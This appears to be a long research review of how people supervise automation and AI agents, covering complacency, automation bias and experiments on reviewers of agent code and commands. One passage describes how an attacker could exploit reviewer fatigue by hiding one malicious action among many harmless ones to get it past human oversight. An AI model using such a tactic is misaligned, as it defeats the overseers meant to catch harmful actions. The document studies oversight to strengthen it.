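To show that the clerk checked less than she should have, the shop needs to know roughly how often the agent errs on the cases she reviews, how much an error costs, and how much effort checking takes, including what other work she would have to leave. It also needs a record of what she looked at, such as whether she opened the order history. Neither missed errors nor a high approval rate establishes that she checked too little. How much she should have checked also depends on whose burdens count, since the clerk bears the effort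 of checking and the shop bears the loss from errors.

Even with simple instruments, the benchmark for how often people should look is open to dispute. In the 1960s John Senders had students watch a bank of dials and press a key when a pointer crossed a limit. Under his standard, taken from communications engineering, an observer must sample a signal at least 2W times a second to reconstruct it, where W is the number of times its fastest component repeats each second. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) gives the line that fitted his results with six dials. According to that line, students looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times a second, roughly half the 0.96 that the standard required. But an observer who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks a second, or 0.48, which is almost exactly how often the students looked.

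Eisma and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 86 people and a modern eye tracker. Participants looked more often at the faster dials, as Senders had found, and their chance of looking at a dial also depended on its pointer's position and speed. People can evidently time their checks sensibly when a system shows signs of approaching trouble, but the refund agent's log contains no such signs.

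Bagheri and Jamieson tried to build the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Their 24 participants flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick, managed its fuel, and watched four engine gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected 14 of them for one group, nine for another, and alternated between 14 and nine for the third. Participants had to correct the remaining faults themselves. The group with the most reliable automation detected the smallest share of the faults it missed and looked at the gauges least. Researchers would previously have taken this as clear complacency.

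Bagheri and Jamieson then estimated how performance on each of the three tasks depended on how often a person looked at it, and calculated the division of looks that would minimise total losses. An optimal monitor would look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, whether or not the automation was reliable. The looking pattern of the group with reliable automation led to the largest losses, but the group with unreliable automation and one of the alternating groups also did significantly worse than the optimum. Nobody could have reached the optimum, because people also had to glance at the keyboard. All groups seemed to get more efficient with practice, though this trend was statistically weak (p = 0.09). Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency is the wrong explanation, because it should have made monitoring worse over time.

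The experiment is useful, but its conclusion depends on how misses were scored. The score was the share of failures missed, so missing two out of two counted the same as missing seven out of seven. This is largely why the optimal rate of checking hardly changed with reliability. If each missed failure had counted equally, the optimal rate would have been lower for reliable automation, and the group that checked least would have been judged more favorably.

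A monitor can also reason well from bad information. Participants in this experiment never learned that they had missed a failure, and the refund clerk usually won't either. If she catches only half of the agent's errors, she will underestimate its error rate, and she might check as often as that estimate justifies but still too little. Anyone who calls her complacent should therefore specify whether they are comparing her with an optimal monitor who knows the true error rate or one who knows only what she could have known.

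### Attention that goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, think that attention plays a role as well as a calculation of odds. They explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of a shift of attention away from the information a person would need to check the automation.

Their model starts with what they call complacency potential, a readiness to pay less attention to a particular system. It is higher when the system has been reliable and consistent, and it also varies with people's attitudes to automation. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation. A clerk whose only task is to read refunds may read them well despite the agent's excellent record. If she is also answering the phone, the refunds are the obvious task to give less attention, so she may open fewer order records or take in little of what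 they show.

Usually nothing goes wrong, because the agent was right. Over the months, each uneventful day makes the clerk slightly more willing to check less carefully the next day. A failure she notices should interrupt the process, but she notices fewer failures as her attention falls. The loop resembles the one Lee and See describe for trust, but it works through attention, so the clerk might honestly say that she trusts the agent no more than before.

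This account predicts that taking away the clerk's phone calls would improve her catch rate even though the agent's record is unchanged. A rational monitor would also check more if checking took less effort, but Parasuraman and Manzey differ in expecting the clerk's attention to fall below what the odds justify, without her ever deciding that it should. They found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent the decline. That fits a learned habit fairly well, since a spell of manual work doesn't change the automation's failure rate.

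The model's weakness is that it has no equations. It lists which factors should matter and whether each should raise or lower checking, but the shop can't use it to predict how far the catch rate will have fallen after 300 clean cases. Because personal, situational and technical factors all interact, the model can also fit many different results after the fact.

Monitoring may also be tiring. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people watching for occasional signals rated the work as mentally demanding on a standard NASA questionnaire, whereas an older view blamed lapses on boredom and low arousal from having too little to do. A clerk who has read 200 correct refunds is probably tired, even though nothing went wrong.

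### Escalating more to a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model around this tiredness. A coding agent proposes actions such as deleting a file or deploying a program. A second piece of software, the guard, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets those below a threshold run, and escalates the rest to a person. In the model, that person's reliability at review number ℓ is

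r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and is down to 20% by the 65th. She never recovers, because the formula has no term for rest.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions he labelled himself. The risk scores came from fixed rules and, for ambiguous actions, from a language model. The study was a simulation with no human reviewers.

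| Capacity C | Escalation rate with the fewest misses | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when the guard escalates only some actions. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions run without review, and if it escalates too many, the reviewer becomes too tired to notice the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions add 44 reviews, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attacker has to send about 100 harmless ones before the reviewer tires.

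Turan says that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people, but fatigue alone doesn't produce it. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so reading more cases catches more errors unless the extra cases use up attention that riskier ones needed. For example, a refund clerk with a capacity of 50 and no risk scores would catch about 34% of the errors if she read all 400 of the day's refunds. If she read a random 20, she would catch every error among them, but that is only 5% of the total. Escalating less makes the shop safer only if the guard can tell which refunds are harmless.

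The peak also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end wouldn't make the review worse in this model, and the peak would disappear. A shop can sort its queue this way under retrospective review, when the whole day's refunds are available at once, but it mostly can't under prior review, because each customer is waiting.

The model doesn't support checking one case in twenty. Its best settings still escalate about two-thirds of actions, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, whereas in late-stage review almost everything is correct. His reviewer also tires at the same rate whether or not she finds anything, so the model doesn't address how a long run of correct decisions affects her.

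### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the clerk's catch rate has fallen from 46% to 10%. Her false alarm rate helps to show why. If she used to object to 1.8% of correct refunds and now objects to 0.05%, d' is still 2, and she has only raised her threshold for objecting. If she still objects to 1.8% of them, d' has dropped to 0.8, so she is getting less information from each refund. She may be tired or distracted, or she may have decided that a closer look isn't worth the time.

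Timing can distinguish some of these theories. Fatigue should lower a reviewer's catch rate over the day and let it recover after a break, whereas a threshold set by prevalence should stay the same as long as prevalence does. If she has reasonably decided to look less closely, she should look more closely when more money is at stake.

The shop would need seeded errors to measure any of this, because at a prevalence of 1% it has too few real ones. But adding ten seeded errors for every 100 real refunds would raise the prevalence to 10%, and the ideal reviewer with equal costs would then catch 46% of errors instead of 10%. The shop would accurately measure how she reviews while the seeds are there, but would greatly overestimate how many errors she catches without them.

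## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation

A shop can rarely measure its clerk's catch rate, because it doesn't know how many errors she has missed. Experimenters can, because they plant every failure themselves. They also control how reliable the automation is and what other tasks the person has, so they can change one of these and measure the effect on the catch rate. In most of the classic experiments, volunteers in a simulated cockpit steer with a joystick while automation monitors some gauges. The automation misses a few faults, which the volunteers are supposed to notice.

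### A steady record and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 participants, who flew four 30-minute simulated flights on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored for malfunctions. The automation detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

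After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed. For some of them, reliability was constantly low, so a good record may matter less than an unchanging one. In Bagheri and Jamieson's later experiment, which had a very similar design, the group with the most reliable automation detected the smallest share of the faults that the automation missed, which points partly the other way. An agent that has just passed an approval gate has a record that is both good and unchanging.

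When participants had nothing to do but monitor, however, they detected the malfunctions that the automation missed very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. So reliability alone did not make people miss failures, at least in sessions of this length. This fits the theory that people monitor a reliable system less when other tasks compete for their attention. It fits equally well with the idea that people monitor rationally, because with no other tasks, watching the gauges takes no attention away from anything else.

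Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, used automation about as reliable as real equipment. In two studies, participants watched an aviation display for failures while flying manually, and the second study tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) published what appear to be the same two studies in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*.

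The difficulty of the monitoring task was one of the strongest influences on performance in Bailey's results. Participants did worse on the more demanding tasks, and their performance on those tasks also declined with experience. This is a concern for the refund clerk, because comparing a customer's message with an order record and a policy is harder than noticing that a pointer has entered a red zone.

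Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well, but trust may not have caused the poor monitoring. Bailey controlled the automation's reliability but not the participants' trust. Higher reliability raised trust and worsened monitoring, and it could have done both even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

Some people seem more prone to complacency about automation than others. *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored automation while steering and managing fuel, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation monitored it worse. They were also worse at steering, which was not automated, and questionnaire scores correlated strongly (0.60) with proneness to boredom, as measured on a separate scale. The questionnaire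 may therefore have identified people who were inattentive in general.

### Missing events and following wrong instructions

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. The detailed figures are in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA whose first study has the same design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response.

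The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. A student who followed a wrong instruction therefore went against an instrument on the same screen that she knew was accurate.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
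|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students working without it. They followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

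Participants still did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid left them worse off only if a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on an ordinary one.

These sums are slightly biased against the aid. Students without it had no wrong instructions to follow, and their total appears to give them full marks on those six events. Scoring was also lenient on unannounced events, where any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. That probably helps explain why students without the aid scored 97% on unannounced events but only 82% on ordinary ones. Both groups benefited from the leniency, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

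Later accounts tend to make the experiment sound worse for automation than it was. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of all 100 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presents the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) puts omission errors at 55% and commission errors at nearly 100%, both well above the averages in Skitka's report. Skitka's report is also inconsistent in places. Its discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on unannounced events at 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.

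Excessive trust does not obviously explain these errors, because the students underestimated the aid on average. Asked afterwards, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right. The true figure was 94% for both. In the terms used for the refund clerk, they trusted the aid too little but still relied on it too much, since they followed most of its wrong instructions.

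Feeling less responsible may partly explain the errors. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. Skitka's table also shows fewer errors among students who thought the aid failed more often, as one would expect, although the accompanying text states the opposite.

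The aid didn't seem to free much attention for anything else. Students who had it steered no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult. This doesn't fit well with the view that people with reliable automation shift their attention to competing tasks, because steering was the main competing task and should have improved. The students' attention may have drifted away from the experiment altogether, or the steering score may have been too crude to show a small gain.

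Skitka's second experiment used the same kind of aid with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. This rate was lower than in the first experiment but still about ten times the rate for students without an aid.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments on how performance depends on the degree of automation. They found that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Skitka's students show both effects in one experiment. The shop will therefore see the benefits of a further step in autonomy almost immediately in its weekly figures. It will see the harm only when the agent fails, and it cannot estimate that harm from a month without failures.

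### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Airport screeners and radiologists search images for objects that are almost never there, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reproduced that situation in a laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Observers looked for tools among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background, and their performance became "disturbingly inaccurate" when the tools were rare. They had no machine to trust, so a clerk might miss rare errors just as often if the refunds had come from a careful colleague.

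*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) covers much larger differences in target frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives what appear to be the study's main figures. Players of a screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 rarest. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which explained 92% of the variation between items.

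Whether people noticed an item depended on how often that particular item appeared. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this to mammograms. Cancer is present in about 0.5% to 1% of routine examinations, but any one sign of it can be ten times rarer. Refund errors also come in different kinds, and a clerk who reliably notices wrong amounts may miss a wrong payment method because she almost never sees one.

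At the shop's sampling rate of one in twenty, a clerk with a catch rate of 92% would notice her first error after about 22 had occurred, on average. With a catch rate of 27%, it would take about 74. These figures may exaggerate the effect of rarity, because players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items. Some misses in such searches are also slips made by answering too quickly. In one experiment, observers caught such slips when they could correct their last response. A clerk who can reopen a refund can do the same if she realises she has slipped.

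The searchers in these experiments missed rare targets even though searching was their only task. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with only one task noticed failures very well, perhaps because the failures were easier to see. In the signal detection model, rarity raises the threshold for objecting, but this matters less if the evidence is clear. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the catch rate of an ideal reviewer who weighs misses and false alarms equally falls from 46% to 10% if d' is 2, but only from 98% to 94% if d' is 5.

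Anyone looking at a gauge would notice a fault on it, but someone looking at a half-transparent tool could still miss it. If this explanation is right, giving the clerk no other duties would help her catch obvious errors, such as an £800 refund for an £80 coat. It would help much less with a gift-card refund that looks like an ordinary one.

### Whether trust attaches to one aid or the whole system

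The shop approved its agent based on its handling of ordinary returns and then let it handle gift cards. How dangerous this is depends on whether people judge each function of a system separately, which psychologists call component-specific trust, or judge the system as a unit, which they call system-wide trust. The process-control operators in Lee and See's review judged each controller separately, since a fault in one did not lower their trust in similar ones.

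In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice tested the two possibilities with 36 participants, who tracked a target in a simulated drone flight while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice with the same kind of task, in which participants could follow or ignore aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid lowered participants' trust in a reliable one, as the system-wide account predicts.

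With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half of the system, so treating the whole system as unreliable was not a large mistake. Later experiments used four and then eight gauges and still found the effect. In the eight-gauge version, one aid was either perfect or 70% reliable. Its false alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than its missed faults did, probably because a false alarm is harder to overlook.

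Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. About half imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. They trusted the autopilot, the landing gear and even the seat-back screens less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. A second study of 120 people, about half of whom imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel light, showed the same pattern. People who felt most negative about automation failing tended to lose the most trust in the other devices. Age, sex and familiarity with automation did not predict how much trust people lost.

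This loss of trust may be rational, because an airline that lets its oxygen masks fail may be careless about all maintenance, including that of the landing gear. However, the participants only imagined the failure, and they might behave differently in a real car or aircraft.

These experiments mostly measured how distrust spreads. The refund agent is the opposite case, where good performance on one task might raise trust in another. If people treat a system as one unit, they should also trust its worst part too much. Suppose one of eight aids is 70% reliable and the others are perfect. Someone who judged only the system as a whole would expect 96% reliability from every aid and overestimate the bad one by 26 percentage points.

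This prediction from the theory may well fail. Lee and See found that a bad experience affects trust more than a good one, so distrust might spread further than trust. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, says it is still unresolved whether users of systems with several parts tell them apart. Lopez gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails, and who may or may not keep trusting the car's other functions. Those functions at least have separate names and controls, unlike the refund agent's.

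### After a visible error

Experimenters have also found people relying on automation too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, which Qadir and Mumtaz summarise as losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. People also underuse automation when they see its answer only after committing to their own. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of college students chose to ignore the aid.

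Algorithm aversion could distort the decision at an approval gate. Suppose the shop's clerks get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong. Over 300 cases, the clerks would make about nine errors, and the agent would have a 95% chance of making at least one. A manager who sees the agent make an error and loses confidence in it will keep the clerks, even though they make more errors.

Aversion and over-reliance are compatible, because aversion begins when someone sees an error, and the refund clerk sees very few errors under sampled review. She could rely on the agent too much for months, then start questioning its decisions on torn seams after one customer complains about a gift card.

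### What a few hours in a laboratory leave out

These experiments are good evidence of cause because experimenters can change only the automation's reliability, or give an aid to only one group, and attribute a difference in the catch rate to that change. An organisation can rarely draw such conclusions from its own records, because the agents that get less supervision have usually performed better and been given easier work.

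The experiments are also short. Participants in the 1993 study had two hours of flying, and Skitka's students had 67 minutes. Bailey's participants were still getting worse over three sessions, so a clerk might be much worse after three months. She might also improve by learning where the agent tends to go wrong and checking those places first. A few sessions can't show which effect would be stronger.

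Automation usually fails far more often in laboratory experiments than an approved agent does in use. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events. If it had failed on 0.1%, most students would have finished all eight flights without seeing a failure. An experimenter can plant a single failure for each person, as Bailey did, but then learns only whether that person caught it. If 20 of 40 people catch the failure, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%.

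The timing of failures also differs. Skitka's aid was imperfect from the start and the students knew it, whereas the refund agent becomes less reliable when gift cards go on sale, and nobody announces the change. Tan and co-authors call this silent reliability degradation. Operators have to infer it from a few scattered errors, some due to chance, while they keep working. Someone who has correctly learned that an agent is reliable may be slow to notice when it no longer is.

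Most of the volunteers were students, and nobody lost money or a job for missing a fault. Expertise doesn't reliably protect professionals from over-reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both complacency and automation bias affect experts, and Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors. Real accountability might still make a clerk more careful, but experiments on students flying for course credit are a poor test of that.

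The cockpit aids also gave only short prompts, which participants could check by glancing at a gauge. An agent built on a language model can write a paragraph explaining why the customer is owed £80. The explanation might reveal that the agent never considered how the customer paid, or be so persuasive that the clerk doesn't open the order record. We can't learn from experiments with gauges which is more likely.

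## Experiments with people reviewing AI agents and AI advice

Checking an agent's code or a written diagnosis is harder than reading a gauge. Since 2025, several research groups have planted errors in such work and counted how many the reviewers stopped.

A reviewer can miss an error because she doesn't look, as when the refund clerk approves a payment without opening the order record. She can also read the whole record and still miss the error, because she doesn't know the gift-card rule or because the screen doesn't show the payment method. Giving her fewer cases might help with the first failure but would do little for the second.

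### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier, a second piece of software that judges each action, would take over most of these approvals by default. The announcement includes an experiment on how well people do the same job.

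Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

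The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance alone would put the catch rate between about 12% and 16%.

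Having a tester review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If testers and the classifier had missed commands independently of each other, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The shortfall suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise. If so, a person who reviews only what the software lets through will face the errors that people are worst at spotting. But six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a single deceptive one could account for most of the 116 misses.

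Anthropic gives no reading times, so we can't be certain that the testers failed to look. The best reason to think they didn't look is that the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous. In the signal detection model, rarity barely lowers an ideal reviewer's catch rate if the evidence is very clear, so testers who read an obviously dangerous command should have blocked it almost every time. If the danger was harder to see (a d' of 2), 13.6% would be unsurprising. Some testers may also have understood the command but approved it because nothing in a study environment seemed worth protecting.

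False alarm rates would help separate these explanations. A careful reader with a d' of 2 who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would object to only about one harmless prompt in a thousand, while a tester rejecting prompts at random would object to harmless and dangerous ones equally often. Anthropic published no false alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier. Without these rates, the 89% is also harder to interpret, because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

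Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation and fatigue would both produce this decline, but neither can explain most of the misses, because testers let about 83% of the commands through even early on. The reviewer in Turan's simulation looks far too accurate by comparison. She caught everything in her first 25 reviews, and her catch rate never fell below 20%.

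The decline may also partly reflect which testers were still being prompted. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment for the swap. A swap after 50 prompts can only happen in a session with more than 50, and testers who approve without reading probably have more of those sessions. To remove this bias, the experimenters would have to assign each tester a prompt number in advance and count those who finished before reaching it. Picking the moment at random within each session wouldn't be enough. The late group was also fairly small. If no group's rate was above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 testers, who would have blocked about 15 commands in total.

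The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work, since the code wasn't theirs and losing a file wouldn't have affected them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Programmers who use Claude Code on their own projects approve 97% of its prompts, but most of those prompts are harmless, so we can't tell from that rate which effect is stronger.

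Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was about to make the classifier the default, and one of its main arguments was that people catch few dangerous commands. It published the counts without a protocol or a list of the commands, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a general estimate until the experiment is independently replicated. Still, the design is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If people caught dangerous commands at four times that rate on their own projects, they would stop 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

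### Deciding whether to check at all

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people decide whether to let an AI agent answer for them without seeing what it will say. They also studied whether experience with an AI on one task affects what people expect of it on another.

The 240 American participants used the same AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

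Participants carried some of their expectations over to the next task. Each additional ten points in a participant's rating of the assistant at the end of one task went with a rating about three to four points higher at the start of the next. This falls between component-specific trust, under which nothing would carry over, and system-wide trust, under which nearly everything would. A clerk who expects the refund agent to be right on 99% of ordinary returns might therefore start out six to eight points more optimistic about gift cards than a clerk who expects 79%.

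Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality, arguing that people should start afresh with an unrelated task. That seems too strict, because participants knew that one assistant was doing all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. They could not have known that the experimenters had set its accuracy on each task separately.

Participants were also more likely to let the assistant answer if they thought it was more accurate. After accounting for those beliefs, participants who were confident in their own ability were less likely to delegate. The study doesn't directly report whether success on one task increased delegation on the next, but the two results can be combined to estimate this. Suppose one person finishes a task believing that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and another finishes believing it is right 30% of the time.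 The first will start the next task expecting accuracy 18 to 26 percentage points higher than the second person expects. If the second would delegate half the time, the first would delegate about 58% to 61% of the time. So a good record on one task probably makes people more likely to skip checking on another, but only somewhat.

Within a task, participants revised their expectations about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the clerk's 90% expectation carries the weight of ten earlier cases, nine of them correct, one error should lower it to 82% under the rule. At half speed, it would fall to about 86%.

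Slow updating matters less after a long clean record, because a single error should then barely change even a perfect reasoner's estimate. If the clerk began with no view about the agent's accuracy and then saw 300 correct refunds, one mistaken gift-card refund should lower her estimate by only a third of a percentage point. She needs to treat the mistake as the first evidence about a new kind of case. Participants in the experiment had help recognizing new kinds of cases, since each task came with its own tutorial and a new screen. Gift-card refunds arrive in the same queue as everything else, so the clerk may carry over much more of her confidence. She also won't see the correct answer after every decision.

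### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people reviewed a coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they checked less as the AI kept succeeding. One said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. Participants could submit their code only after it passed the check, and they were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

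One task asked for a program that kept a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily have revealed the error. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance when it should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which Dissanayake and colleagues had results. The researchers worked out where each review ended by combining logs of participants' actions with their messages to the agent.

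| How the review ended | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Participant made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Participant tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

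Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the compulsory check. In 33, participants looked further but still didn't recognise the defect. It is hard to separate not looking from not recognising the defect, however, because the 23 general checks among those 33 cases included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code, which take almost no thought. If all 23 count as not looking, 29 failures came from not looking and ten from people who had thought about what might go wrong.

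An approval log would have recorded activity in most of these reviews. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43% for those who missed one), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer on average (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), but some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect after they found it.

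Participants' confidence gave little warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least within one person's work. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher for the one they caught. This difference may partly reflect hindsight, since finding a defect gives people reason to feel they were thorough.

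Knowledge of the task helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A shop that needs someone to review refunds should probably look for experience with refunds, even in someone who has never used an agent.

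After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They made additional checks in about 92% of reviews both before and after, but after the feedback their checks more often exposed the defect and they more often understood what they saw. Everyone received the same feedback at the same point, so the improvement could come from the feedback or from practice.

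A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If one good result undoes the effect, an occasional obvious mistake by the refund agent won't keep the clerk careful for a month. However, the group with the intervening task had only six people, and different tasks tended to appear in different positions. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

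The detection rate also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall rate of 39% therefore reflects these six defects more than programmers in general.

### A clearer view of the agent's work

If people look and can't see the error, one option is to show them better evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in writing, with screenshots.

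In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work with the existing trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer afterward. The estimate was in the trace, but participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

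In the second study, the researchers compared three shorter displays they had made by hand. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price.

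For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the original interface and half with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
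| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

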